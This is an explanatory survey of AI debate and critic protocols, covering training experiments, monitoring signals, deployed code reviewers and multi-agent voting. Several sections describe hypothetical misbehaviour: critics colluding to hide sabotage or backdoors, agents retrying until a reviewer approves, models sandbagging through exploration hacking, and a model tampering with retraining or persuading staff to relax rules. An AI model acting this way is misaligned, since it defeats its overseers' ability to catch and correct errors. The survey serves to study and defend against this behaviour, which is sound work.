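One of the successful critiques is less reassuring than it looks. The task was to find the average number of moves a walker needs to visit every point of a tree when moving at random. The proposer wrote a program using a formula it had checked against only one example.

A weak critique used a tree with a centre and two outer points as a test case. It gave an average of 6 moves, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave an average of 4 for the same tree, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

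The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one outer point. After that, every two moves take the walker back through the centre to an outer point, which is the unvisited one half the time, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The critique that exposed the program's error was also wrong. Selection had rewarded a number that didn't match the formula, and the judge didn't catch the mistake.

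Letting the judge reason before it answered changed little on the programming problems. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques improved accuracy considerably. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

#### Should the critic be fixed or trained?

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from their preliminary training runs, where a frozen critic didn't help.

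The amount of pressure on the critic may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make behaviour common that the original model almost never shows. A trick that beats one fixed critic may work on thousands of problems, but Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each problem, so its method could not reward a trick for working on many of them. The group suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the original one.

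The critics may also have differed in quality. Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger model than the judge it advised. Kenton and colleagues don't report how well their frozen critics could tell right answers from wrong ones, and the audit by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic no better at this than the judge would not have helped.

The null result also doesn't rule out a small benefit. Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points in DeepMind's main experiment, and an effect of that size would be very hard to detect with 28 problems.

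The difference in pressure seems the most likely explanation, but testing this would take full training runs with fixed and trained critics, with the same starting model and judge. Until then, a developer could begin with a fixed critic, which is simpler, and regularly test the proposer against a critic not used in its training. If the proposer wins much more often against the fixed critic, it has probably learned that critic's weaknesses, and the developer should start training the critic too.

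### Debaters that barely learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on a version of prover-estimator debate, where the critic estimates the probability of each subclaim instead of choosing one to attack. They used QuALITY, the reading test from earlier debate experiments, and separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B as proposer and critic.

Each debate starts with the claim that a particular answer is correct. At the end, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks the last subclaim several times and takes a majority vote.

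The critic's training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A critic that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The proposer earned rewards for finding subclaims that the critic had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. The critic trained in every iteration and the proposer in every fifth, so that the critic could keep up with the proposer.

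Neither the critic nor the proposer improved reliably. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not improve steadily either.

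Guan and Hou found that all four of the theoretical assumptions they examined had failed:

- The critic's probabilities did not become well calibrated. In a sample debate they stayed near 50%, although the critic could read the story.
- The proposer did not produce stable decompositions. Its subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support.
- The debaters did not learn good responses to each other.
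- The final checks gave noisy rewards that had little to do with correctness.

The poor decompositions probably caused much of the failure. When a subclaim has little to do with the original claim, checking it provides little evidence about the answer, so both debaters learn from noise.

Guan and Hou's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. In the main experiment, the proposer received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a flat KL divergence is unsurprising. The flat divergence is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the debaters learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses, because a proposer that hardly changes can't have learned much of a strategy.

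The theorem guarantees a reward only to a proposer that can find stable subclaims and answer them, and the proposer in this experiment apparently couldn't. The critic's reward also differed from the one in the published protocol, where one debater's gain is the other's loss. The experiment shows that setting up the game is not enough to make small models learn it, but it doesn't show whether capable models would.

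Guan and Hou suggest adding the difficult parts one at a time:

1. Test the final checks on claims that a program can verify, and continue only if the rewards are consistent.
2. Measure how well the proposer's subclaims relate to the original claim before any reinforcement learning.
3. Train the critic separately on good subclaims until its probabilities are accurate.
4. Freeze the critic and restrict the proposer to a few types of subclaim, such as quoting evidence or identifying a contradiction.
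5. Train both debaters, with many critic updates for each proposer update.
6. Test obfuscated arguments only after this training is stable.

A flat KL divergence usually points to a problem with the training setup, although a capable model that deliberately avoided exploring could produce the same curve. Invalid outputs should be counted separately because they can be mistaken for good results. In Guan and Hou's runs without training, some apparently perfect Brier scores came from debates where the critic hadn't given a valid probability.

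### What to monitor during training

| Signal | Warning sign | Likely cause | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with a held-out answer key, such as MCC | Falls during training | Either debater is hacking the judge | Yes |
| Share of right answers rejected | Rises | Spurious critiques | Yes |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | Rises | The proposer is fooling the judge, or the critic is too weak | Yes |
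| Overall acceptance rate | Approaches 0% or 100% | One debater dominates, or the tasks are too hard or too easy | No |
| Length and tone of critiques | Critiques press against the word limit, with more bold text and capitals | The critic is replacing evidence with emphasis | No |
| Critic's concessions | Disappear, or turn into attacks in the last speech | The critic attacks whether or not it has found an error | No |
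| Win rates between earlier and later checkpoints | Later versions do no better against a fixed opponent | Learning has stopped, or the debaters are going in circles | No |
| Verdicts after swapping the order of simultaneous final statements | Change often | The judge favours a position in the transcript | No |
| KL divergence and reward | Both stay flat from the start | Too few updates or noisy rewards | No |

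When the real tasks have no clear answers, testing on a separate set of solved problems may miss tricks that work only on the real tasks, so the signals that don't require known answers remain important.

Pairing a proposer and a critic from different checkpoints helps explain a change in the share of solutions the judge accepts. If that share falls from 70% to 40%, the developer can pair the new proposer with the old critic. If the judge again accepts 70%, the change in the critic explains the fall. To find out whether the critic has become better at finding errors or at bluffing, someone has to read a sample of critiques and check their specific claims, such as a quotation from the solution or an input on which the code supposedly fails.

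Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger judge that plays no part in training, but that judge may be misled by some of the same tricks as the training judge. Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and formed ten panels of three from the five best. The panels were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time, no better than the best single judge at 89.6%, because the judges made mostly the same mistakes.

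If K judges each err with probability ε and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

ε(1 − ε)(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Averaging the scores of three judges reduces the error variance to a third of one judge's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 87% of one judge's, so the extra judges add very little.

Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters in training can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury whose members share those blind spots may amplify the error. Panels of people may do better than panels of models. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among human judges was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, while none of the panels of AI judges improved significantly.

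Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that training is going well. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies debates that a person should read.

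## Using debate to check a deployed system's outputs

After training, a developer can run a debate on an answer before anyone acts on it, and use the verdict to decide whether to accept the answer.

### Setting up a one-off check

The developer has to choose which outputs to debate, who plays the critic, who judges, and what happens after a rejection.

Few systems need a debate about everything they do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewer approved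 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven.

That rule selects outputs by the damage they could do, but outputs can also be selected by size. The system in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* assigns more reviewing agents to large or complex code changes and gives trivial ones a lighter review. Size is an imperfect guide to potential damage, though. In one of Anthropic's cases, a one-line change would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

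The critic has to find errors that the judge would miss, and a developer can test beforehand whether it does by using the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend. The critic also needs the right tools. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 access to a project's whole codebase and let it run the code. GPT-5 then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

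A critic from training may not be suitable for checking a deployed system's outputs, so Trębacz and colleagues train their deployed reviewer separately. They point out that a check used in training can be oversensitive without doing much harm, and can use extra information about what the task requires. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author intended, and engineers will ignore it if it flags problems too often.

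A single critique followed by a verdict is a sensible starting format, since rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A model can judge routine decisions. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the agent doing the work because training pushes that agent to finish its task, which makes an approval step another obstacle. When a decision has larger consequences, the judge can be a person. Anthropic's reviewing agents, for example, comment on code but can't approve it.

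After a rejection, the system can try again, ask a person or stop. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot and asked the user about the other three. The reviewer helps by giving a reason for each denial.

Unlimited retries would undermine the check. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong output, an agent that submits five different wrong versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted. OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials, partly to keep the agent from learning how to get past the reviewer.

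### Counting the errors

The following figures are invented. A system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A judge working alone accepts 30% of the wrong outputs, and debate cuts this to 20%. The judge rejects 5% of the correct outputs with or without debate.

| | Judge alone | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 150 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 350 | 400 |
| Right outputs accepted | 9,025 | 9,025 |
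| Right outputs rejected | 475 | 475 |

In the example, debate stops 50 more errors than the judge alone. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 5% with no checking, 1.6% with the judge alone and 1.1% with debate, so the judge alone provides most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues also measured fewer wrong acceptances with debate than with consultancy in the three pairings where debate helped.

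The judge rejects 400 wrong outputs and 475 right ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistaken. If only 50 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same judge would reject 40 wrong outputs and about 498 right ones. A check that looks accurate in a test with many wrong answers can therefore reject mostly correct outputs in a system that rarely makes mistakes.

Overall accuracy would make this check look useless, since the judge scores 94.25% and accepting everything would score 95%. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error, for which Trębacz and colleagues give a formula. The expected value of raising an alarm is

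P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here C(saved) is the cost that a correct alarm avoids, C(verification) is the cost of having a person check the alarm, and C(false alarm) is the further cost if the alarm is wrong. In the example, 46% of alarms are correct. Suppose checking an alarm costs $50 and a false one causes another $20 of delay. The average alarm is then worth about $168 if catching an error saves $500, but loses $15 if it saves $100.

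OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers can switch off a code reviewer that annoys them. The same choice would be harder to defend when checking an action that could leak private data, where C(saved) is much larger.

### Cost and delay

The cost of a check depends heavily on how thorough it is. In the largest Qwen pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, one critique and verdict cost about 2.1 cents, or $210 for 10,000 outputs. If these checks caught the 50 additional errors in the example, each would cost about $4 to catch. Anthropic says its code reviews cost $15 to $25 on average. At that price, each of the same errors would cost $3,000 to $5,000 to catch. The two systems do very different work, and catching a bug in a large code change may well be worth that much, but catching an error in a chatbot answer rarely would be.

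Debating only selected outputs reduces the cost. Suppose the developer debates only the 2,000 riskiest outputs, which include 300 of the 500 wrong ones. The judge accepts 60 of those 300 after a debate and 60 of the other 200 without one, so 120 errors get through. Debating every output would let 100 through but cost five times as much.

Delay matters more for some outputs than others. Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average, which is acceptable for a code change waiting for a person's approval anyway. An agent that needs permission every few minutes can't wait that long. OpenAI's reviewer of agent actions therefore uses a model with a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks. Even so, the reviewer interrupts users about 200 times less often than manual approval.

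If errors are easy to reverse, the developer can release outputs immediately and debate a sample of them later. In the example, debating a random 5% would catch about 20 of the 500 wrong outputs. This might reveal a recurring problem, but it wouldn't protect the users who received the other 480.

There is some evidence that checking work can take much less compute than producing it. OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. The test set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the result doesn't cover bugs that both reviewers would miss.

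### Debaters that don't oppose each other

A debate is useful as a check only if the critic tries to win. Suppose a coding model inserts a backdoor into a program, and a second copy of the model reviews the code. If the first copy is willing to sabotage its developer, the second may be willing to keep quiet about it. They may not need to communicate, because each can predict what the other would do from what it would do itself. The judge then sees a critic review the code and report no problems.

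This would be hard to distinguish from honest agreement. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. Before training changed its behaviour, the critic often missed the proposer's blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. A weak judge has little reason to doubt such a concession.

Kenton and colleagues accept the objection when the models are already misaligned. They say a developer should start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, train them on debates, and only then run occasional full debates in deployment to catch bad behaviour. During training, a critic that stays silent about a flaw receives less reward than one that reports it, so each update pushes the model away from collusion before it can become established.

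This argument for training first is reasonable, but it does not fully cover deployment. A critic checking live outputs is rewarded for an objection only if training continues, and a model that can tell deployment from training might behave differently in each. Google DeepMind's team has not tested whether critics trained this way would report sabotage by a copy of themselves. Their experiments used only misalignment induced by prompts, which they consider a mild test.

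Debate training could also make the critic object too often to be a useful check. By the end of the mathematics runs, the critic rarely conceded. If it objects to nearly every output, its objections don't help the judge decide which ones to stop. The developer may need to retrain it for accuracy, which could weaken its incentive to oppose the proposer.

Because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, OpenAI checks for signs that the reviewer is too lenient on the model's own work. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors alter the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective and that oversight hasn't weakened much, but they acknowledge that these measures are indirect. People and models write different kinds of code,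 and an author's decision to change something doesn't prove that the comment was right. With less computation, the reviewer's ability to find bugs also fell more for code written by Codex than for code written by people.

A developer can test for collusion more directly by planting sabotage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to subvert a company's research and see whether the oversight used in production detects the sabotage. A critic that recognised the test could report planted sabotage and ignore real sabotage. Using a critic from another company would make shared goals and blind spots less likely, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

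### When a person decides

A human judge can't collude with the debaters in the same way, but may trust them too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that the model they were questioning was usually, but not always, right.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned the model, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly.

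The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Half of them had also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, which is similar to a debate without rebuttals. The arguments made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Reading both sides made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer, which is useful only when that answer is wrong. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a further experiment to confirm it.

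Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Some people can therefore cross-examine a model successfully, although participants overall did worse than the model.

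In the second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online. Half of them also received guidance from the model on what to look up, but the guidance gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so a developer can't assume that a longer human check is more reliable.

#### Checks that the model can't steer

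Zhang and colleagues examine what a person can establish by questioning one model with no opponent. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the model's claim at the first failed check and accepting it if enough checks succeed. The person counts only the checks as evidence, however persuasive the model's explanations are.

One example is a conference schedule that a model outputs with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and checks it against the records. Because the choice is random, the model can't direct the organiser's attention to the parts that work.

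Suppose a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, and the organiser always recognises a broken requirement when checking it. After 29 random checks, the chance of accepting a bad schedule is below 5%. But suppose each check of a good schedule has a 1% chance of failing because the model gives an inadequate reply or the organiser misreads the records. The good schedule then has only a 75% chance of passing all 29 checks. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to 97%.

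More checks can also tire the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort, so each check gets less of it as the number of checks grows. Small checks help only if each is so much easier than reviewing the whole claim that the reviewer makes fewer mistakes.

Random checks are poor at finding a single conflict among hundreds of requirements. A good critic could point to the conflict, leaving the organiser with only one thing to check. If the critic reported no conflict, the organiser would still need the random checks, because the lack of a report could mean that the schedule is sound, the critic missed something, or the critic is colluding.

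Zhang and colleagues' own tests used a second language model as the questioner, and no people took part. On two sets of hard questions, the answers the questioner accepted without asking for revisions were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. The mathematical guarantee applies only when someone can justify the assumed error rates for the particular task and reviewer.

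### What companies use today

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier laboratory using debate or a similar protocol in production. However, companies do use critics on live work, particularly code. According to the same paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, which is more than people can easily read.

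Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main codebase. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was checking every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

Anthropic released its own code reviewer to customers in March 2026, after months of internal use. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The share of pull requests that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

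These figures show that engineers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs got through. An engineer may also ignore a bad comment without marking it as wrong, so the 1% could understate false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI now need bug fixes later, which comes closer to measuring missed bugs, but they give no figure or comparison group. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

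These systems resemble the single critique that Elasky and colleagues found worked as well as a full debate, and they show that this format is practical on a large scale. They aren't full debates, because the author doesn't argue back before a judge and the reviewer isn't rewarded for getting a change rejected.

In Critique, an optional feature of Microsoft's Researcher agent, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for completeness, sources and citations before the user sees it. Claude improves the draft instead of just accepting or rejecting it, so the feature is partly a form of problem solving. The launch post by gauravanand (2026), *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on 100 complex research tasks. This comparison can't show how much the second model contributed,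 because the two products differ in other ways.

### Checking every answer and retraining

Checking an output can block an error, but the model may repeat it. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a system in which every verdict also becomes training data. Their 2025 paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

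In a hypothetical setting, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own research. A typical task, such as choosing a rule for storing information in an agent's software, would take a person in 2025 between 5 and 15 days of work. The company uses two copies of the model. One answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company resets the data centre after each run.

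The main concern is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. The company therefore holds a debate about every answer and action, and retrains the model on the verdicts after every k decisions. A separately trained version of the model also debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged sound in every debate.

Requiring a unanimous result means rejecting more sound papers. With the error rates from the earlier example, five independent debates would accept about one in 3,000 false papers but reject 23% of sound ones. The debates wouldn't really be independent, though, because a flaw that the checking model can't recognise could survive all five.

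The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Retraining keeps that share from growing during deployment.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

#### How errors add up

The argument applies to low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let L be the most that a single decision can cost compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, and let T be the number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

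Lk√T

This is a regret bound, and the square root describes a learner that makes harmful mistakes less and less often. If the expected loss from decision number t is proportional to 1/√t, the losses add up to about 2√T times the constant of proportionality, so a hundred times as many decisions lead to only ten times the total loss. The factor k accounts for the model repeating a mistake until it is next retrained.

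Debate is not a perfect training objective. Suppose the model is still wrong in a share ε of cases at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues then give a bound on the order of

Lk√T + LεT

The table uses L = 1, retraining after every 10 decisions and an error rate of 1%, and ignores constant factors.

| Decisions | Loss while learning (k√T) | Loss from remaining errors (εT) | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
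| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

The loss from learning becomes negligible per decision, but the loss from remaining errors doesn't, because retraining can't remove mistakes that keep passing the debates. More frequent retraining reduces only the loss from learning. Both terms of the bound grow with L, and if one decision could let the model escape or cause a disaster, L would be so large that the bound would offer no reassurance.

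#### Has the model tried its best strategies?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of sabotage. Its reward would level off, and the developer might conclude that it had learned to debate well.

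Buhl and colleagues therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. This would also help with collusion, because a critic that deliberately overlooks a flaw could earn more by reporting it, and that missed reward should be detectable.

One way to look for strong objections that the critic has missed is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, there were probably few left to find, although the critic might still be holding back. The developer could also sample many outputs from a more trusted model to estimate what further exploration would achieve, or train another model to predict it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

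Later evidence makes the concern more concrete. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. However, the successful resistance came from the models that the researchers had trained to underperform.

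A commenter on the version of the sketch that UK AISI published online argued that exploration guarantees contain most of the difficulty of alignment. Suppose a model knows a password that the judge could easily check. Ordinary exploration would almost never find the password, so a complete guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can verify. The commenter thought that handling less extreme cases was feasible.

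The sketch doesn't need a complete guarantee if the setting is low-stakes. A critic that ignores one flaw in 1,000 loses very little reward, so a developer would struggle to detect the problem, but the few errors that slipped through would also do little harm. The weaker guarantee isn't enough if a single hidden error could do serious harm.

#### What is still missing

The claim about equilibrium had little evidence in 2025. Buhl and colleagues cited efficient algorithms for games small enough to write out in a table, which is far from training a language model. The best evidence since then comes from Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, in which the debaters improved and then levelled off, with no clear cycles. But training can also level off because it got stuck before reaching an equilibrium of the whole game, and Guan and Hou's small models barely learned. The October 2026 protocol makes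 honesty a dominant strategy, which might be easier to learn, but nobody has reported training with it.

Researchers have made more theoretical progress on the claim that good play leads to correct answers. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which had not yet been published. Its inventors have since proved a theorem, which they later corrected, showing that the protocol can resist obfuscated arguments when the arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues noted that the protocol doesn't stop a debater from using one term in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this, but it would have to be combined with prover-estimator debate in a single protocol.

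Mistakes by human judges remain a weak point. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives reasons to worry about both, because either kind can make the model wrong more often than the judge.

The claim that errors won't increase depends on retraining working as planned. The debates continue to cover the model's tasks as they change, so the model doesn't have to generalise perfectly from its original training. This protection disappears if updates come too late or if the model interferes with them.

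In the online discussion, a co-author of the sketch called its claim about harmless errors the weakest. The model might persuade staff to relax the rules, or tamper with the retraining process inside the data centre. Buhl and colleagues propose estimating how many bad actions sabotage would require and comparing this with the expected number of errors. A run of 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate would contain about 10 errors, so sabotage that required 30 bad actions might seem unlikely.

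However, an average error rate doesn't limit the number of errors in any single run. Over 100 runs, the same rate allows 1,000 errors, and 30 of them could occur together in one run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to build on another, but it doesn't prevent many errors within a run. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages. Debates about whether each statement is true might also miss a series of papers that contain no false statements but are subtly misleading.

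Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. For settings where one mistake could be disastrous, they suggested debating several candidate actions before the model carries out any of them. The developer could then reject a dangerous action instead of correcting the model afterwards, but would again face the false alarms and delays of a one-off check.

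## Having several models debate to produce an answer

Developers sometimes use multi-agent debate to find a better answer, rather than just to stop a wrong one. Several models discuss a question, with no winner and usually no judge. The complexity theorems don't cover this use, because they assume that the proposer can already find the answer. The case for it rests on experiments and depends on whether discussion produces better answers than asking the same model the question more times.

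### The standard procedure

Most later work copies the procedure that Du and colleagues set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several copies of a model (the agents) answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
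4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

In one example problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When 40% of the file has arrived, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download starts over. ChatGPT answered that the download would take 120 minutes in total, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, made a different mistake and answered 100 minutes. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the right answer, 160 minutes, which a vote between the two first answers could not have produced because both were wrong.

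The main experiments used three copies of a 2023 version of ChatGPT and two rounds of revision. On arithmetic problems, debate produced the right answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a vote among three. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, debate scored 85.0%, compared with 77.0% for a single copy and 81.0% for the vote. The GSM8K figures come from 100 problems and have standard errors of about four percentage points, so debate's lead over the vote there could be due to chance.

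Du and colleagues also found that the agents agreed with each other fairly readily. Prompts that presented other agents' answers only as advice slowed agreement and led to better final answers.

### Comparing a discussion with a vote

In the 2023 experiments, three agents each wrote a first answer and two revisions, making nine answers in total, but they were compared with a vote over only three answers. A fairer comparison would be a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, a method known as self-consistency. Even that would slightly favour debate, because the agents also use computation to read each other's answers before each revision.

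Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using the original prompts and model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A single answer was right on 76.7% of the problems.

| Answers generated | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The discussion barely beat a vote among three answers, and the second round of revision did not improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that multi-agent debate works mainly as another way to find the answer that many attempts agree on. When they asked single models to review their own answers without outside feedback, accuracy usually fell. GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K problems dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews.

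*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a vote over five agents' first answers with the conclusions five agents reached after two, three or five rounds of discussion. Across seven benchmarks, the vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. The best discussions averaged 73.8% and 69.9%, even though they generated 15 answers instead of five. Nearly all of the Qwen gap comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. Llama's gap is still about two points without arithmetic.

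*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, and uses nine generations for each method.

| Task | One answer | Vote over nine | Three agents, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
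| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The only statistically significant difference is on common sense, where the vote did better. The discussions used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Ferreira and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024) and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), as evidence of the same pattern with copies of one model.

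The first results from Ferreira and colleagues made the discussions look worse than they were. A transcript grows with every round, and with five models that reason at length, it outgrew the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In some seven-agent discussions, more than 93% of the final answers were empty. The discussions scored 1.8 points below the vote at first, and level with it after the researchers enlarged the windows.

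#### Results that favour discussion

Some comparisons favor discussion over voting. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) matched methods by estimated running time, including the time needed to move a model's weights through memory. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right 64.3% of the time with a single answer, 68.7% with the best vote and 70.0% with the best discussion. A related method, mixture-of-agents, reached 71.4%. In that method, several copies of the model answer, each copy in further layers combines all the answers from the layer before, and one last copy writes the final answer.

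The discussion beat the vote by 13 questions out of 1,000. Each score is also the best of several settings, chosen on the same questions. This favours the discussion, because it has two settings to vary (the numbers of agents and rounds) and a vote has only one. Mixture-of-agents led by about twice as much, which is harder to dismiss. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend adding agents before adding rounds, because the best discussions always had just two rounds.

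*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compared discussions among four agents with votes over 20 answers. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the discussions averaged 74.8% and the votes 71.6% over eight sets of questions. But 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference come from one set of 60 questions on morality, where the discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. With OLMo-3-7B, the discussions averaged 1.9 points higher than the votes, though they scored higher on four sets and lower on four.

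These experiments show that a discussion usually beats a single answer. They don't show that it reliably beats a vote using the same amount of compute, although it may have a small advantage for some models and tasks. Most of the models were small, partly because the largest ones already get nearly everything right on such benchmarks.

### Why a discussion might change nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball at random and gives the answer that matches its colour. For each answer it receives from another agent, and for its own, it adds one ball of that colour to the urn.

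Suppose each of three agents starts with an urn holding six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, 1.8 of the three first answers are right. The exchange adds one ball to every urn for each of these answers. Each urn then holds 13 balls, and on average 7.8 of them, still 60%, are for the right answer.

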